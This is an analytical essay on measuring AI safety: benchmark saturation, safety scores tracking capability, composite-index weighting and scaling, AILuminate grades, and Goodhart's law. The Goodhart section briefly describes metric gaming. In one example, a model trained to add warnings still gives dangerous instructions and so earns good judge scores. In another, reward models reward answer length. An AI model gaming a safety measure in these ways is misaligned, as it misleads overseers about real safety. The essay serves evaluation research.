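Saturation affects both methods because benchmark scores that barely vary cannot correlate strongly with anything. A low correlation between a saturated benchmark and another may therefore result from the lack of variation, even if both benchmarks measure the same property.

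Item response theory can recover some of the detail lost in percentage scores. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, yet the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look almost the same, but they mean about 43 failures and one failure per 1,000 prompts.

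The wider scale adds no new evidence. The information a prompt provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. A prompt that a model passes 99% of the time provides only about 4% as much information as an equally discriminating prompt that it passes half the time. The ability estimates for the safest models therefore depend on a few failures.

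Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on the model being tested. A benchmark that is too easy for the top models on a public leaderboard may work well for a small model that fails a third of its prompts. A developer testing a mitigation should check the model's score without the mitigation before deciding whether to use the benchmark.

### Would the ranking survive a change of benchmarks?

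A composite could mix several properties and still rank models consistently. Generalisability theory, another method from psychology, tests this by estimating how much of the variation in scores would persist under other acceptable conditions. The G coefficient is:

G = stable variance between models / (stable variance between models + error variance)

A value near 1 means the models would keep their positions if the conditions changed, and a value near 0 means their positions depend almost entirely on the conditions.

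*Safety Under Scaffolding* applied this to a composite of four safety benchmarks, with each model tested directly and in three scaffolds, and found the reliability of about 0.25 mentioned earlier (G = 0.251). Its figures imply that stable differences between models were typically about 2.6 percentage points, while the typical error was about 4.5 points. The largest source of variation, at roughly 59% of the total, was that different models scored as safer on different benchmarks.

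But the 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, which covers everything from a worthless index to a very good one. The interval is this wide mainly because the calculation used only five models, since a sixth had no valid sycophancy results. Other reasonable choices changed the estimate considerably. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark gave 0.58, using all six models with a method that tolerates missing data gave 0.37, and using the data before exclusions gave 0.00. All three intervals included zero.

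The analysis doesn't establish whether the index is reliable. That is still a reason not to base a release decision on it, because anyone who wants to use an index should have evidence that it works. More tests might help. The study projects a G of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, but this projection is based on the same uncertain estimates.

### Do the scores just track capability?

Safety scores might agree only because more capable models do better on most tests, including tests labelled "safety". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for this explanation. It applied principal component analysis to 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, to find the single weighted combination on which models varied most. This combination captured about 71% of the variance among 26 chat models, and each model's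 value on it became its capability score. The paper then correlated that score with each safety benchmark, after scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Area | Benchmarks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Oversight of stronger models | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78 to 0.89 |
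| Bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions), CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP (three subjects) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could present a larger model as progress on safety, a practice they called "safetywashing".

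Their own figures also show that capability cannot be the one property behind all safety scores, because more capable models did better on TruthfulQA and worse on sycophancy. An average of those two benchmarks could look unrelated to capability even though each score is strongly related to it.

The models in that study are more than two years old, and later results are more mixed. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. That agrees with the 2024 study, where the BBQ questions with a clear answer correlated with capability at 0.77. This overlap is a practical problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act unsafely as agents, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and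 LMArena Elo, a rating based on users' votes.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. The share of safe records that models correctly cleared, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. Another weakness of F1 is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though those five did distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

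The same study shows that correlations across a small number of models can be misleading. Among the first seven models, those better at recognizing safe records as safe on R-Judge appeared to refuse fewer harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. Analyses of five models warrant at least as much caution.

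Safety benchmarks do not seem to measure a single property, even after the influence of capability is removed. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the 2024 data for benchmarks that do not simply rise with capability. Many of them had very low correlations with each other, but the three jailbreak tests were a clear exception. Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge and found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). The evidence is better for a narrow property, the tendency to comply with harmful requests, than for general safety.

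Model size could also account for part of any one of these factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of capability results appeared to be a stand-in for the number of parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models with about one billion to one trillion parameters, and their factor analysis included no measure of size or capability. However, size is unlikely to be the main driver of both refusal strictness and truthfulness, because those two barely correlate.

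### An index can be a deliberate summary

A defender of a safety index can reply that an index doesn't have to detect an underlying property to be useful. A consumer price index combines rent, bread and bus fares to summarise what a typical household pays, and nobody thinks that one hidden property causes all three prices or expects them to rise together. A safety index could similarly combine harmful compliance, over-refusal and sycophancy because the developer cares about all three.

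I think this reply refutes the claim that a composite with several factors must be meaningless. It also changes what the developer has to justify. If an index is supposed to detect one property, its components should correlate, and the data can help set their weights. Leaving out one of several similar benchmarks makes the estimate noisier but does not change what is being estimated. If an index is a summary, its components need not correlate, but leaving one out changes what the index means.

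Duplicate benchmarks also change the weights in an average. An equal-weight average of four refusal benchmarks and one truthfulness benchmark gives refusal 80% of the weight. In a summary, that weighting is a value judgement the developer may have made by accident. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to justify the weights in any aggregate and to report distinct abilities separately.

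A safety index differs from a price index in where its weights come from. Statisticians can base the weights in a price index on surveys of household spending, while those in a safety index rest largely on judgement. A five-point rise in a safety index is a rise in a particular weighted mix of outcomes, and it means the model became safer only if one accepts the weights.

The low G coefficient also has to be interpreted differently for a summary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* treated its four benchmarks as a sample from many possible ones, so it counted disagreement between them as error. If a developer defines the index as only those four benchmarks, that disagreement is part of what the index records. The developer would still need to measure the error from variation between scaffolds or repeated runs.

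### Differences between models and effects within one

All the factor analyses above compare different models, while a mitigation changes one model. Scores that correlate across models need not change together within one model, just as taller adults tend to weigh more, but an adult who gains weight does not grow taller. Correlations across models reflect every difference between those models, whereas a mitigation may alter only one thing.

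Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A mitigation that simply made a model more cautious would follow that pattern, but one that taught it to recognise harmful intent could reduce harmful compliance without raising over-refusal, or even lower both. The correlation of about −0.7 suggests that reducing harmful compliance without raising over-refusal is uncommon among existing models, but it doesn't show that a developer can't achieve it.

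*Safety Under Scaffolding* provides some direct evidence on changes within models because it compared the same models with and without scaffolds. A test of a mitigation would make the same kind of comparison, though scaffolds are not mitigations. One scaffold used multiple agents. Another, map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers. The table gives the change in measured safety in percentage points.

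| Benchmark | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (over-refusal) | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All benchmarks pooled | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold lowered the bias score by more than seven points and raised the truthfulness score by four, but its pooled result fell within the study's two-point range for a negligible effect. Someone who saw only the pooled result would miss both changes. Models also reacted differently to the same change. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on sycophancy and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

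A benchmark that is closely tied to capability can still be useful for testing a mitigation, provided that the mitigation does not change capability. For example, the Brier score grades probability forecasts on both accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that the score correlated with accuracy at 0.955 across chat models, so it is a misleading way to compare their calibration. They accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. The developer has to check that capability has not changed, because extra training can affect a model's knowledge as well as its behaviour.

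To find out whether the effects of mitigations share one underlying factor, researchers would need a different table, with a row for each mitigation applied to the same starting model and a column for the change in each outcome. If nearly all the mitigations that reduced harmful compliance also reduced sycophancy and deception, a single index would describe their effects well. Researchers would have to repeat the test with several starting models, since the scores of Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions under the same scaffold.

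## How is a composite index built, and how much do its weights matter?

To turn several outcomes into one number, a developer has to choose the outcomes, put them on a common scale, weight them, combine them, and check whether the result depends on those choices. Statisticians have long experience with these steps because governments and international bodies publish many indices that rank countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a widely used guide, and most of its advice also applies to mitigations.

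Suppose that a developer has two candidate mitigations, A and B, and scores each from 0 to 1 on three outcomes, with higher always better:

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm resistance (harmful requests refused) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness (harmless requests answered) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Audit result (long conversations without a lapse) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both average 0.60. Other reasonable ways of building the index would put A ahead, and others again would put B ahead.

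### Choosing the outcomes

The OECD handbook begins with a definition because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". It advises builders to decide what they want to measure before looking at which data exist. Safety teams may be tempted to do the reverse, since public benchmarks are free and a new audit is expensive.

The handbook also warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as an innovation index does when it adds research spending to the number of new products. The equivalent mistake here would be to give a mitigation credit for the number of safety examples in its training data or the hours testers spent attacking it. Those inputs may be good reasons to expect an improvement, but they don't show that one occurred.

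Builders must also deal with missing data at this stage. They can drop incomplete cases or estimate the missing values, but most estimation methods assume that those values resemble the rest once other known facts are taken into account. This assumption can fail. For example, people with high incomes are less likely to report them, so the average of the reported incomes is too low. Similarly, if a provider's filter blocks the most dangerous test prompts before they reach the model, the model's answers to the remaining prompts are a poor guide to how it would have answered the blocked ones.

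Before combining outcomes into an index, builders should check how the outcomes correlate, as in the factor analyses of safety benchmarks. Factor analysis needs many more cases than outcomes, so a developer with four mitigations and eight outcomes can't learn much from it.

### How a losing entrant can pick the winner

Outcomes often come in different units, such as percentages, severity grades and numbers of attempts. The handbook lists several ways to put them on one scale:

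| Method | What it does | Do other entrants affect a score? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Replaces each score with its position | Yes |
| Standardisation (z-scores) | Subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation | Yes |
| Min–max | Sets the worst entrant to 0 and the best to 1 | Yes |
| Distance to a reference | Compares each score with a fixed target or baseline | Only if the reference is an entrant |
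| Categories | Assigns points to bands or grades | Only if the bands depend on the entrants |

Scoring by category relies on an unstated assumption about how far apart the categories are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, uses the US grade-point system, in which the step from D to C counts as much as the step from B to A.

Min–max scaling is popular because it is simple and every outcome ends up between 0 and 1:

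scaled score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

But the worst and best scores depend on which mitigations are being compared. If we use only the first two outcomes, harm resistance and helpfulness, and weight them equally, A leads B by 0.65 to 0.60 on the raw scores. Min–max scaling gives A scores of 1 and 0 and B scores of 0 and 1, so they tie at 0.50. With only two mitigations, the method records only which one scored higher on each outcome, so a lead of one percentage point would count as much as a lead of fifty.

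Now add a third mitigation, C:

| C's raw scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third entrant | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Harm resistance 0, helpfulness 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Harm resistance 0.70, helpfulness 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

C comes last both times, but including it changes which of the other two wins. When C scores 0 on harm resistance, the range on that outcome grows from 0.30 to 0.90, and B moves from the bottom of the range to two thirds of the way up. The range on helpfulness is still 0.20, so one raw point of helpfulness now counts 4.5 times as much as one raw point of harm resistance, although both outcomes have a nominal weight of one half. In the other case, C widens the range on helpfulness instead, and one raw point of harm resistance counts twice as much as one raw point of helpfulness.

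For this reason, the OECD handbook describes extreme values as possible "unintended benchmarks". Someone who wanted A to win could add a mitigation to the comparison that made the model useless.

Fixed end points avoid the problem. If the outcomes are already shares between 0 and 1, the developer can leave them unscaled. Headroom closed doesn't depend on other mitigations either, but it changes the weights in another way. The hypothetical team from the first section had 0.40 of headroom on harmful requests and only 0.05 on harmless ones, so with equal nominal weights, each point of over-refusal counted eight times as much as a point of harmful compliance. This is why the same data produced a modest gain on the raw average and a clear failure on headroom closed.

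### Weights as exchange rates

Most indices are weighted averages:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x is an outcome's score and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1. If harm resistance has a weight of 0.5 and the other two outcomes have 0.25 each, A scores 0.675 and B still scores 0.60. When the other two weights are equal, A scores higher than B whenever harm resistance has a weight above one third.

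In an average, these weights determine how much gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another, though people usually read them as statements of importance. With weights of 0.5 for harm resistance and 0.25 for helpfulness, one extra point of harm resistance makes up for a loss of two points of helpfulness, whatever the starting level. A developer may agree that harm resistance is twice as important as helpfulness and still reject that trade for a model that already refuses 60% of harmless requests.

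### Compensation under different rules

In a weighted average, a gain on one measure can fully offset losses on others. Compared with B, mitigation A gains 0.30 on harm resistance and loses 0.20 on helpfulness and 0.10 on the audit. With equal weights, the gain exactly offsets the losses, so A and B get the same score.

A geometric mean allows less compensation. It multiplies the scores and takes a root, which for three equally weighted outcomes is:

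(x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3)

The exchange rate now depends on the scores. At B's scores, a point of helpfulness is worth a point of harm resistance. At A's scores, where helpfulness is low and harm resistance is high, a small gain in helpfulness is worth 2.25 times as much as an equal gain in harm resistance. If the index is instead the minimum score, a high score can't compensate for a low one. A's index would be its helpfulness score of 0.40, even if A refused every harmful request.

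| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Average, harm resistance weighted 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.56 | 0.60 | B |
| Geometric mean, harm resistance weighted 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |

With the geometric mean, A still beats B if harm resistance has enough weight, but the weight required rises from 0.33 to about 0.42.

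Each rule has practical drawbacks. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and it doesn't work with negative numbers, so a developer can't apply it to headroom closed when a mitigation has made an outcome worse. The minimum depends entirely on one outcome, which may be the one with the noisiest data.

The OECD handbook recommends non-compensatory methods when weights are meant to express importance. In a simple version, the developer compares two mitigations outcome by outcome and gives each one the weights of the outcomes on which it does better. B wins by two thirds to one third if the weights are equal, and the two tie if harm resistance gets half the weight. The drawback is that the method ignores the size of each lead, so A would get no extra credit for refusing 90% of harmful requests instead of 61%.

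The handbook suggests these methods when people would not accept that a gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another, as with economic growth and social cohesion. A developer could likewise ask whether any reduction in over-refusal would justify somewhat more harmful answers. If so, an average may be defensible; otherwise, it implies a trade-off that the developer would not accept.

### Why an outcome's influence can differ from its weight

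Even the exchange rate doesn't show how much an outcome affects a ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally. She averages the three scores. If the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of the others, and none of the three are correlated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the average. Teaching and administration account for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but its own definition gives 11%, and the three shares have to add up to 100% when the scores are uncorrelated.)

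The dean can fix this by standardising the scores so that they vary equally. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for each of them and only 0.23 for publications. A lecturer who concentrated on research could reasonably complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

Paruolo and colleagues measure an outcome's influence by its main effect:

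main effect = variance of the expected index, given the outcome / total variance of the index

This is the proportion by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if every entrant had the same score on that outcome. If the index and the outcome are linearly related, it equals their squared correlation. The researchers calculated it for six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, a component's influence differed greatly from its declared importance. Often, because of correlations among the components, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the declared importance.

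The problem could be more extreme for safety outcomes, because some of them are negatively correlated. Across existing models, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look harmful correlate at about −0.7. If an index gave equal weight to these two outcomes and a third that correlates with neither, all standardised, the third would have a main effect of 0.63 and the other two only 0.06 each. The first two would largely cancel out, so the third would decide most of the ranking despite its nominal weight of one third.

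A mismatch like this is not always a fault. If every mitigation has the same audit result, the audit shouldn't affect which one ranks first, however important it is. When a developer compares one treated model with its untreated original on a fixed scale, each outcome contributes its change multiplied by its weight. The mismatch matters when developers rank many mitigations and tell readers that the weights show what drove the result. They could check that claim by publishing each outcome's correlation with the index. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) provides three tools for examining the effect of weights in more detail.

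### Counting one outcome twice

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, provides a clear case of the extra weight that duplicate components give an outcome. The study tested twelve models with 400 harmful requests each, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. For readers who want a single number, it combines four sub-scores in a geometric mean:

- the attack success rate with jailbreaks
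- the share of replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply
- the uplift, or how far attack success rises when jailbreaks replace plain requests
- the gap between attack success on cybercrime and on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

The first and third components correlate at 0.996 because plain requests succeeded only 2% to 17% of the time, so subtracting that rate from the jailbreak rate changes little. The index therefore counts attack success twice, as Pal acknowledges, and gives half its weight to two nearly identical measures.

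The problem seems to have little effect in this case. Recalculating the index from the published rates without uplift raises the model Phi-3.5-mini's score only from about 78 to about 79 out of 100, because its sub-scores are fairly similar.

A worse defect of uplift as a component is that it can fall when a model becomes less safe. Suppose a model complies with 10% of plain harmful requests and 60% of jailbroken ones. If a mitigation raised the first figure to 40% and left the second unchanged, uplift would fall from 50 points to 20, and the model's index would improve.

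The sub-scores also use min–max scaling across the twelve models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest, scores 0 overall. If Pal had included a model that did worse on every sub-score, Qwen's total would have risen above 0 even with the same answers. Pal presents the index as descriptive only, and an index built this way can support little more than that.

Two indicators can be correlated without double counting the same outcome. The OECD handbook describes an index of electronic business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88. Someone could treat these as one outcome or as two steps in adopting technology, and the correlation doesn't show which is right.

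### Weights that nobody argued for

Many published indices use equal weights and give little reason for doing so. The Human Development Index gives equal importance to income, education and life expectancy. Paruolo and colleagues describe both this weighting and the choice of those three dimensions as value judgements.

*Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* weights its 166 indicators equally because the United Nations regards its development goals as indivisible and because unequal weights could reflect the index builders' own preferences. Since 57 of the indicators concern the environment, the environment receives 34% of the total weight, a share that nobody chose directly. The study also publishes each country's results on the separate indicators, so readers can see weaknesses that the average hides.

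Weighting everything equally is still a choice of weights, as the OECD handbook points out, and it can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement. It may be a sensible starting point when there is no reason to prefer other weights. But the builder should at least say whether prompts, benchmarks or kinds of harm are weighted equally, since each choice gives a different index.

### How AILuminate turns hazards into a grade

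AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, weights responses equally. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and specialised advice. A group of language models labels each response to a single prompt as violating or not violating the benchmark's standard. The score is the percentage of violating responses, and MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

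relative ratio = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

To set the reference rate, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores. It does this for the overall grade and separately for each hazard. In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 as its safety benchmark, with the same grades and 12,000 private prompts per language for official tests. A draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, uses the same grading logic.

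The overall grade is calculated from all the responses together, not by averaging the hazard grades. A violating answer about defamation counts as much as one about weapons, and a hazard with more prompts has more influence. Suppose the 12 hazards had equal numbers of prompts and the reference rate was 2% on each. A system that violated the standard on 10% of weapons prompts and 0.5% of the rest would have an overall rate of 1.3% and be graded Good overall. Its separate grade for weapons would be Poor, which a buyer who read only the overall grade would miss.

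Grades are also too coarse for judging a mitigation. With a reference rate of 2%, a mitigation that cut violations from 2.9% to 1.1% would leave the model at Good, while one that cut them from 3.1% to 2.9% would lift it from Fair to Good. If better open models halved the reference rate to 1%, a model at 2.9% would drop from Good to Fair without changing.

Errors by the automated graders add to the difficulty, because Ghosh and colleagues tuned them to miss as few violations as possible and they therefore flag many acceptable answers. The same bias affects the reference systems' results, which offsets part of the effect, but a system's margin of error can still span more than one grade. MLCommons designed the grades for non-specialists deciding whether to buy, release or permit a system. A developer testing a mitigation would do better to compare the violation rates for each hazard before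 and after applying it.

### Weights drawn from harm

Developers could base their weights on the harm each failure is likely to cause. Safety engineers usually treat risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. For a chatbot, likelihood has two parts, since someone has to make the request and the model has to comply:

expected harm = how often people ask × how often the model complies × harm per answer

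Yu and colleagues calculate the first two parts for Claude 3 Haiku. They take refusal rates from the benchmark AIR 2024 and estimates of how common each kind of request is from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They multiply each prevalence by one minus the refusal rate. Two of their printed products don't follow from the figures beside them, so the last column recalculates all four:

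| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Printed product | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

Violence is by far the largest source of unrefused requests in the printed version, but after the correction, sexual content accounts for about six times as many as violence. The paper's main point still holds, because refusal rates that all exceed 0.8 correspond to exposures that differ by a factor of about 800.

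Prevalence can greatly change the value of a mitigation. Refusing every self-harm request instead of 97.8% of them would prevent about one answer per 100,000 requests. Raising the refusal rate for sexual content by two percentage points would prevent about 119. Judged only by the number of answers prevented, the second mitigation looks about 108 times as good.

Severity could reverse that. The developer only needs to judge whether an average self-harm answer is more than 108 times as harmful as an average sexual one, not put an exact figure on the harm of each. Many people might say that it is, especially if most of the sexual requests are for fiction about adults. Others would want to see the requests before deciding.

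The exposure figures are rough too. AIR's prompts may be easier or harder to refuse than real users' requests, so multiplying its refusal rates by prevalence figures from another source gives only an approximation. Prevalence also varies by product. A homework helper for children will receive different requests than a general chatbot will, so the same mitigation could need different weights in each.

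The approach works worst for rare catastrophes. A sample of ordinary conversations may contain no serious attempt to build a biological weapon, which would give that category a weight of zero. The number of attempts could also rise once people learned that a model would help. And if reasonable estimates of the expected harm differ by a factor of a thousand, the choice of estimate will determine the index and the other outcomes will hardly matter. For these catastrophes, a gate seems easier to defend than a weight.

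### Who should set the weights?

Statistical methods can produce weights without asking anyone to choose them. Ren and colleagues used one such method, principal component analysis, to build their capability score. The OECD handbook notes that it minimises the contribution of any component that doesn't vary with the others. A safety index built this way could give almost no weight to a rare and unusual failure, which may be the one people most want to prevent.

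Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each entrant the weights that produce its highest score. This has some appeal for comparing countries with different priorities. Mitigation A could score 0.90 with all the weight on harm resistance. A developer who used this method to judge its own mitigation would be choosing the measure that makes the mitigation look best.

The alternative is to ask people to set the weights. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, often 100, among the components. The handbook says this works best with at most 10 to 12 components, because experts find longer lists too demanding. Opinion polls are cheaper and cover more people. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* reports that the OECD's Better Life Index asks individuals to rate different parts of life, and notes that people differ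 in what they consider important.

If the index is an average, its weights work as exchange rates between its components. It would therefore be better to ask how many extra refusals of harmless requests someone would accept to prevent one harmful answer of a specified kind than to ask how important each component is. The answers may be uncomfortable to give, but they translate directly into weights.

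Developers know most about what the tests measure, but they also have an interest in weights that make their mitigation look successful. It would be reasonable for them to define the outcomes and explain the tests, while people outside the team decide how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. Those people should include some who could be hurt by harmful answers and some whose legitimate work a cautious model would obstruct, such as nurses asking about overdoses. They will probably disagree, in which case the developer can run the analysis with a range of weights instead of an average.

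### What a sensitivity analysis must show

The OECD handbook distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which shows how much the index could change when the builder's choices and the data vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choice that affects it most. The builder tries different outcomes, scales, weights, aggregation rules and treatments of missing data, and accounts for measurement error.

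Whether A or B ranks higher depends on which outcomes are included and how they are weighted. With equal weights, dropping harm resistance puts B ahead, while dropping either of the other outcomes puts A ahead. If every possible set of weights is equally plausible, A has the higher average under 45% of them and B under 55%. Measurement error matters too. A's largest lead in the earlier table is 0.075, and if each score came from 100 independent trials, the 95% margin of error on that lead would be about 0.074.

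A sensitivity analysis should also compare each mitigation with the untreated model, because the main question is whether the mitigation beats it. Suppose the untreated model scores 0.50 on harm resistance, 0.70 on helpfulness and 0.50 on the audit. Its equal-weight average is 0.567, which A and B both beat by 0.033.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the untreated average when | Harm resistance has more than three quarters of helpfulness's weight | Helpfulness has less than half the total weight |
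| Share of all possible weights | 57% | 75% |
| Geometric mean (untreated: 0.559) | 0.565 | 0.600 |
| Minimum (untreated: 0.50) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The evidence for B is stronger because B improves on the untreated model under more weights and under all three aggregation rules. A improves on it only slightly under the geometric mean and not at all under the minimum. The equal-weight averages do not show this difference.

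The break-even weights in the first row are probably the most useful result to publish, since readers can compare them with their own values. The percentages in the second row are less informative because they count an index that almost ignores harmful answers the same as one that a regulator might propose. It would be better to base them on a range of weights from the people consulted, which the developer should register before seeing the scores.

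Sometimes the weights don't matter. A mitigation that improves at least one outcome and worsens none can't lower a weighted average, whatever the non-negative weights. If it improves some outcomes and worsens others, and the sign of the overall change flips within the range of weights that reasonable people proposed, the developer should report that the index doesn't settle whether the mitigation works.

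## What happens to a measure when people optimise for it?

Even an index with sensible weights may stop tracking safety once people try to raise it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Campbell's law, a similar statement from social science, adds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

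If a developer chooses mitigations by their refusal scores, those scores may stop predicting safety (Goodhart's law). Staff whose bonuses depend on the scores may also train the model on the test prompts instead of doing work that would have made it safer (Campbell's law).

Optimising for a measure can make it worthless or even harmful, depending on the kind of error it contains. Some measures stay useful however hard people select on them. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, which is too strong as a general rule.

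### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, picking the option with the highest score also favours errors that raise the score. If a team tries many safety prompts and keeps the top scorer, that prompt is probably good, but luck in the test questions probably also raised its score.

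In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a measure and the goal holds over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among typical chat models, those that refuse a larger share of harmful test requests probably give attackers less help. But a mitigation might reach 100% refusal by making the model reject any message that mentions drugs. The higher score would then no longer mean less harm, because the model would also reject a message from a parent whose child has swallowed some pills.

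Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with reward models, which score a model's answers during training as a stand-in for human ratings. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and choosing answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, safe models may often add warnings to their answers. A mitigation that trained a model to add warnings could earn good scores from a judge even if the model still gave dangerous instructions. The developer could check for this by deleting the warnings and grading the answers again.

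Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people using the measure. A company that sells safety filters might learn which public benchmark its customers consult and block those exact prompts. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects" in this category, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A lab that paid testers for each jailbreak they found could get a hundred trivial variants of one attack.

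A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since Goodhart was writing about control, and choosing the best option from a finished list is not control. Regressional error still deserves attention because it arises whenever someone chooses the best option by a noisy score.

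A mitigation that does well on a benchmark and badly in an audit could fit any of the four categories. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask for evidence of the mechanism itself before anyone assigns a failure to one of them.

### Why the best of 150 looks better than it is

To model the regressional case, suppose that a mitigation's measured effect M is its true effect G plus noise. G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so a candidate with G = 0 has an average true effect.

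For such variables, the expected value of G rises in a straight line with M. The slope of the line is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since the noise is independent of G, that covariance is just var(G), while the variance of M is var(G) + var(noise). So for a candidate with a measured effect of m:

expected G = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

If both variances equal 1, the expected true effect is half the measured one, because G and the noise then have the same distribution and so contribute equally to the score on average.

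Now suppose a developer tests 150 candidates. Their scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore about 3.75, and its expected true effect is about 1.87.

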